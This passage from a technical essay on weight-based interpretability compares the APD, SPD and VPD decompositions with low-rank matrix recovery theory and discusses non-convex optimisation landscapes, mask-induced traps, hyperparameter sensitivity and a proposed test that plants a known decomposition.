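Removing the two subcomponents separately lowers the log-odds by 1.86 and 1.32, or 3.19 in total, and removing both together lowers them by 3.22. The effects therefore add up almost exactly, whichever figure belongs to which layer. The model mostly switched to other closing marks, such as a round bracket, so the subtraction removed the specific prediction of an angle bracket but not the general prediction of a closing mark. However, this result covers only one pair of subcomponents on one prompt, and parameter linearity has to hold for all combinations.

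On the same prompt, Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 subcomponents that were enough to predict the bracket when they scaled every subcomponent by its importance. These 14 failed completely in a stricter test that applied adversarial masks to the other subcomponents. Some of the supposedly unused weights can evidently still disrupt the computation.

Bushnaq and colleagues also estimated how much the subcomponents of the first MLP matrix in each layer interfere at shared neurons. Their measure is large if two subcomponents write to the same neurons and are often important at the same time. In the model's first layer, most pairs scored far below the level that would indicate substantial interaction. Many of the exceptions were pairs within the same cluster or pairs involving one of a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. The measure is crude and doesn't show how much an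 interaction affects the output, but the results suggest that many mechanisms could be subtracted without disturbing the others.

The table sets the evidence for the four assumptions side by side.

| Assumption | Where it holds | Where it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rank | Products of attention matrices, LoRA updates, and possibly the parts of some matrices that the model needs | Full weight matrices, whose small singular values can matter | Spectra from Staats and colleagues, theorems and experiments from Kobayashi and colleagues, subcomponent counts from Bushnaq and colleagues |
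| Incoherence | Roughly, for VPD's attention subcomponents across heads | Read vectors aligned with the activations, and matrices with single very large weights | Alignment measured by Staats and colleagues, comparisons of heads by Bushnaq and colleagues |
| Small, random or sparse noise | No clear case in trained weights | Interference weights, which are dense, depend on the mechanisms and can outweigh them | Calculation for the pentagon, adversarial masks in VPD |
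| Parameter linearity | The pentagon's columns, some hand-designed networks and some removals in a language model | Features that share a linear map, and VPD's subcomponents under adversarial masks | The three-direction example, removal tests by Bushnaq and colleagues |

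## Whether optimisation finds the right decomposition

Even if one decomposition of a network's weights is clearly the best, training may end at another. Convex programmes avoid this problem because all their local minima are global. APD, SPD and VPD optimise the read and write vectors directly, which makes their objectives non-convex. Practical methods for low-rank matrix recovery usually optimise a matrix's factors directly too, and for some problems researchers have proved that the non-convexity does not prevent them from finding the right matrix.

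### From convex programmes to factors

A nuclear norm programme optimises over the whole unknown matrix. In 2003 Burer and Monteiro proposed writing the matrix as a product UVᵀ and optimising U and V instead. For a million-by-million matrix, this reduces the number of entries from a trillion to 20 million if U and V have ten columns each. The number of columns limits the rank, so the objective needs no rank penalty.

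Factorising the matrix makes the objective non-convex. The pairs (U, V) and (−U, −V) have the same product and average to zero, so if the objective were convex, zero would be at least as good as the right answer. Early guarantees for factorised methods required a starting point close to the answer, usually from an SVD, but practitioners generally succeeded from random starting points.

Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, explain this success with a symmetric rank-one matrix zzᵀ, where z has length one. If every entry is known, the task is to minimise

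½ ‖zzᵀ − xxᵀ‖².

The gradient is zero where ‖x‖² x = (z·x) z. Then x = cz with c³ = c, so x is z, −z or zero. At x = tz the objective is ½(1 − t²)², which decreases as t moves away from zero, so zero is not a minimum. The only minima are z and −z, and both give the right matrix.

Solving for x directly is harder when entries are missing, so Ge and colleagues found a second proof that uses only sums over matrix entries. At a local minimum, the gradient is zero, which gives (x·z)² = ‖x‖⁴. The objective also cannot curve downwards in the direction z, which gives ‖x‖² + 2(x·z)² ≥ 1, so ‖x‖² is at least 1/3 and x·z is nonzero. The zero gradient also gives (x·z)(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0, so x has length one and, by the first equation, must be z or −z. If x and z are incoherent, a large random sample of entries approximates each of these sums well, and the conclusion still holds.

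### What the landscape theorems require

The full theorem covers symmetric matrices of the form UUᵀ with any small rank. Every local minimum gives the right matrix if that matrix is incoherent, its nonzero singular values are not too unequal, and enough entries, chosen at random, are known. An extra penalty on long rows of U keeps U incoherent during the search.

*Global Optimality of Local Search for Low Rank Matrix Recovery* (Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro, 2016) proved a similar result for matrix sensing, in which each observation is a weighted sum of the entries. The result requires a restricted isometry constant below 1/5 for matrices of rank 2r, measured with squared lengths. If the observations are noisy and the constant is below 1/10, every local minimum is close to the right matrix. *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems* (Ge, Jin and Zheng, 2017) extended both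 results to products UVᵀ and covered robust PCA. In these problems, every point with zero gradient that is not a local minimum has a direction in which the objective clearly falls, so gradient descent with a little noise can leave it.

The guarantees rest on three conditions:

- A low-rank matrix fits the observations, at least approximately.
- The loss is quadratic in the matrix, so its curvature is the same everywhere.
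- The observations roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. In completion this holds only for incoherent ones.

Gradient descent often works with fewer observations than the theorems require. Bhojanapalli and colleagues recovered random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 1 to 20 from about 2nr observations, roughly twice the degrees of freedom. Random starts did as well as starts from an SVD. The completion bound for UVᵀ is much stricter because it grows with the sixth power of the rank. For a 768 × 768 matrix with the lowest coherence and equal singular values, it requires 55% of the entries at rank two and more entries than the matrix has at rank three, even with the bound's unspecified constant set to 1.

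The third condition matters even when the observations determine the answer. Here is an example adapted from one by Bhojanapalli and colleagues. Let X = xxᵀ with x = (a, b), and minimise

(X₁₁ + X₂₂ − 1)² + (X₁₁ − 1)² + 3X₁₂².

The three terms determine every entry of X, and the objective is zero at x = (1, 0). But there is also a local minimum at x = (0, 1), where the objective is 1. It is a minimum because moving a slightly away from 0 lowers the second term by about 2a² and raises the third by about 3a².

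### The right product is not the right parts

All these theorems guarantee recovery of the product UVᵀ, but not of the right columns of U and V. For the factorisation UVᵀ, Ge, Jin and Zheng add a penalty that keeps the two factors balanced in size, but rotating the columns of both factors in the same way changes neither the product nor the penalty. This ambiguity is harmless in matrix completion, where the goal is to recover the product, but it matters in weight decomposition, where the analyst already knows the product and wants to find the columns.

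SPD's faithfulness loss, taken alone, is a matrix recovery problem with every entry observed. Bhojanapalli and colleagues note that such problems have long been known to have no bad local minima. The theory therefore guarantees success at faithfulness, which VPD's delta component makes trivial.

The rest of the objective meets none of the conditions for these theorems. The reconstruction loss compares outputs after several nonlinear layers, so its curvature varies with the parameters. Even in a linear network, the masked weights are sums of terms m·UVᵀ, in which the mask m multiplies the unknown vectors. The mask also depends on a second network, which learns to predict importances while the subcomponents are still changing. In VPD, an adversary also changes the masks during training, so the optimiser is not minimising a fixed function.

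### Masks with limits

Limiting the importances to values between 0 and 1 can create traps of its own. Suppose that removing one subcomponent completely causes a squared error of 1, that the output is linear in its mask and that its vectors stay fixed. With importance g, random masks cause an average error of (1 − g)²/3, to which SPD adds a penalty λgᵖ. Here are the results for λ = 0.1:

| Power p | Best importance | Loss there | Is g = 0 also a local minimum? |
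|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.09 | No |
| ½ | 0.92 | 0.10 | Yes, with a loss of 0.33 |

With p = ½, the penalty rises infinitely steeply from zero, so once an optimiser has set the importance of a necessary subcomponent to zero, any small increase would raise the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues used p = 1 or 2 in their toy experiments, which avoids this problem.

Clipping can also trap the optimisation. If the predictor's raw output is below 0 or above 1, small changes to it do not affect the clipped value, so the gradient is zero. SPD therefore uses a slope of 0.01 outside these limits. This helps the search, but the slope below zero lets masks become slightly negative, which can distort the objective. This fits the later finding that negative masks had caused most of SPD's spurious splitting.

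Limits can create bad minima in ordinary matrix recovery too. Zhang (2025), in *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima*, studied factors whose entries may not be negative. With perfect measurement and a true matrix of rank one, there are no bad local minima. But for any restricted isometry constant above zero, however small, Zhang constructed measurements that create one. In a two-dimensional case with a constant of about 0.25, the objective is

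f(a, b) = ½ [(a² − 1)² + 2a²b² + b⁴ + ½(a² − 1)(b² − 0.2ab)].

The first three terms are the error under perfect measurement, and the last is the distortion. The right answer is (1, 0), where f is zero. At (0, 0.5), f is 0.469, and slightly increasing a makes f larger. Decreasing a would lower f and lead to (−1, 0), which gives the same matrix as (1, 0), but the sign restriction forbids that.

Giving the factors extra columns does not remove such minima under the sign restriction, but it does help without that restriction. The constant must then be below 1/(1 + √(r*/r)), where r* is the true rank and r is the number of columns. This limit rises from 1/2 when r = r* to 2/3 when r = 4r*.

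However, the trap in the example is shallow. As a increases to 0.018, f rises by only 0.0002 and then falls, so gradient descent with a little noise would probably escape. Zhang also reports that methods that require non-negative factors often work as well in practice as methods that don't.

As in this problem, the changes that would lower SPD's loss from a bad point may lie outside the allowed range. But SPD limits only the importances, and the entries of U and V can have either sign. A subcomponent with zero importance also still receives random masks between 0 and 1, so training can continue to update its vectors. Zhang's theorem therefore shows only that nearly perfect measurements would not rule out bad minima in SPD, not that SPD has them.

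### Sensitivity to small changes

Another warning comes from matrix sensing when the factors have more columns than the true rank and the loss sums absolute errors instead of squared ones. This loss is robust to a few very wrong observations, but it has kinks wherever an error is zero. In *On the Absence of Identifiable Manifolds in Finite-Max Composite Optimization*, Wang, Ma and Fattahi ran 50 pairs of trials from random points near the true matrix. The usual method, a version of gradient descent for functions with kinks, converged to the true matrix on the original problem but not after a small random perturbation of it.

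Their theorems describe the shape of the objective and do not address this failure. Many guarantees for functions with kinks assume that the solution lies on a smooth surface along which the objective is also smooth. Wang and colleagues proved that in problems like this one, the true solution very probably does not. Theorists often set such points aside because adding almost any small linear term to the objective removes them. But Wang and colleagues give an example of an objective that is never negative and has no bad local minima, yet falls without limit far from the origin once any nonzero linear term is added, however small.

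SPD and VPD also start with many more parts than they need, and their clipped importances and ReLUs add kinks to the loss. VPD's adversary adds more, because the worst mask can change abruptly. But their reconstruction losses are squared errors or KL divergences, which are smooth in the outputs. Wang and colleagues also did not test masked networks. The similarity is a reason to repeat decompositions with slightly different data or loss weights, but it isn't evidence that they would fail.

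### APD's settings

Experiments on toy networks give more direct evidence about the search. Braun and colleagues used different settings for each of their five networks:

| Network | Features or functions active on average | k | Weight of minimality loss | Weight of simplicity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 40 features in ten dimensions | 2 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 functions, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 10 |
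| 100 functions, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 2 | 7 |
| Hand-written trigonometric functions | 0.2 | 0.222 | 5 | 5 |

The right k thus ranged from half the average number of active features to 1.28 times the number of active functions. Braun and colleagues chose these settings without comparing alternatives systematically, and they expect that more uniform settings would also work. In their experience, the loss weights had a significant effect, k had somewhat less, and the learning-rate schedule and length of training had little. The later SPD paper instead stresses APD's sensitivity to k. For the pentagon, training worked only when Braun and colleagues computed the attributions from the components instead of the original network.

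On the network with 100 functions, a better optimiser would not necessarily have stopped APD from merging and splitting functions, because the objective encourages merging at k = 1 and splitting at k = 1.28. At k = 1, about half of all batches contain more active functions than the number of components APD may use, so a component that computes two functions lowers the minimality loss. At k = 1.28, APD may use more components than there are active functions in almost every batch. When the researchers then allowed only one component per input, the error was large for a noticeable share of the functions. In the two-layer network, restricting each component to rank one in each layer almost completely removed both faults, even at k = 1.28.

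The network for four trigonometric functions is harder to diagnose. Each function uses its own ten neurons, so the correct decomposition is clear, but small changes to the settings led to very different results. Even in the run that Braun and colleagues picked from many, some components contain weights that the network does not have, and two are missing output weights that appear in other components instead. The researchers suggest that hand-written weights may be harder to decompose than trained ones, or that the simplicity loss penalises a component too heavily for using a layer on its own. The second explanation would be a fault of the objective, which better optimisation would not correct.

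### SPD's greater stability

SPD's results on the pentagon and the 40-feature model were consistent across random seeds and required less tuning than APD's. SPD also decomposed a network that spreads 102 functions over 51 neurons in three layers, while APD had trouble with networks deeper than two layers. However, Bushnaq and colleagues report that results for the two- and three-layer networks still depended on the seed. They also do not understand why the subcomponents in the two-layer network used the neurons slightly too strongly.

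"Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" attributes the improvement over APD partly to dropping k, dropping the simplicity loss and testing removals directly. It also notes that nearly every subcomponent receives a gradient on every input, whereas APD trains only the selected components. These reasons are plausible, but SPD made all four changes at once, so the comparison does not show which mattered most.

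SPD still requires a weight for the importance penalty. Too high a weight shrinks the importances, and too low a weight leaves several subcomponents handling the same function. Bushnaq and colleagues say this weight needs much less precise tuning than k, although their values range from 0.003 for the pentagon to 0.000005 for the three-layer network. Some of that 600-fold range may reflect the different sizes of the networks. They expect any positive weight, however small, to make the desired decomposition the global optimum in an ideal case without batch noise, rounding or interference from unused mechanisms, but real training has all three.

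### A test with a planted answer

A wrong decomposition can result from a faulty objective or a failed search, and an experiment with known parts could tell them apart. The 40-feature model would be a good first case, followed by larger networks that researchers build by adding up small circuits. The experiment would have four steps:

1. Set the subcomponents to the true parts, keep them fixed and train only the importance predictor. Record the total loss.
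2. Release the subcomponents and continue training from there.
3. Train from many random starts with the same settings.
4. Fix the subcomponents from each of these runs and retrain the predictor as in the first step, so that a poorly trained predictor does not distort the comparison.

All versions must use the same data and masks for the final measurement. For VPD, those masks should come from a long adversarial search, since a short one can miss serious errors.

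| Training from the true parts | Training from random starts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays there | Finds the true parts | Objective and search both work |
| Stays there | Ends at other parts with a higher loss | The search failed |
| Stays there | Ends at other parts with the same loss | The objective has several equally good answers |
| Stays there | Ends at other parts with a lower loss | The objective prefers a wrong answer |
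| Moves away to a lower loss | Any result | The objective does not have a minimum at the true parts |

APD on the pentagon should fall in the last row. Shortening the true columns lowers its simplicity loss, so even a perfect optimiser would shorten them.

Further runs could start from the true parts with 1%, 10% or 50% random error added. If only the runs with 1% error returned to the true parts, the objective would have the right minimum, but a random start would rarely find it. More subcomponents or a different training schedule might then help, though neither would fix a faulty objective.

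In a language model, researchers can plant only part of the correct decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting an identity matrix into one layer and checking whether SPD recovers it as a single high-rank component. They also suggest testing SPD on the embedding matrix, where each token should have its own mechanism. Failing either test would reveal a problem, but passing would be weaker evidence, because both cases are simpler than most of what a language model learns, and a planted circuit added to the weights satisfies parameter linearity by construction.
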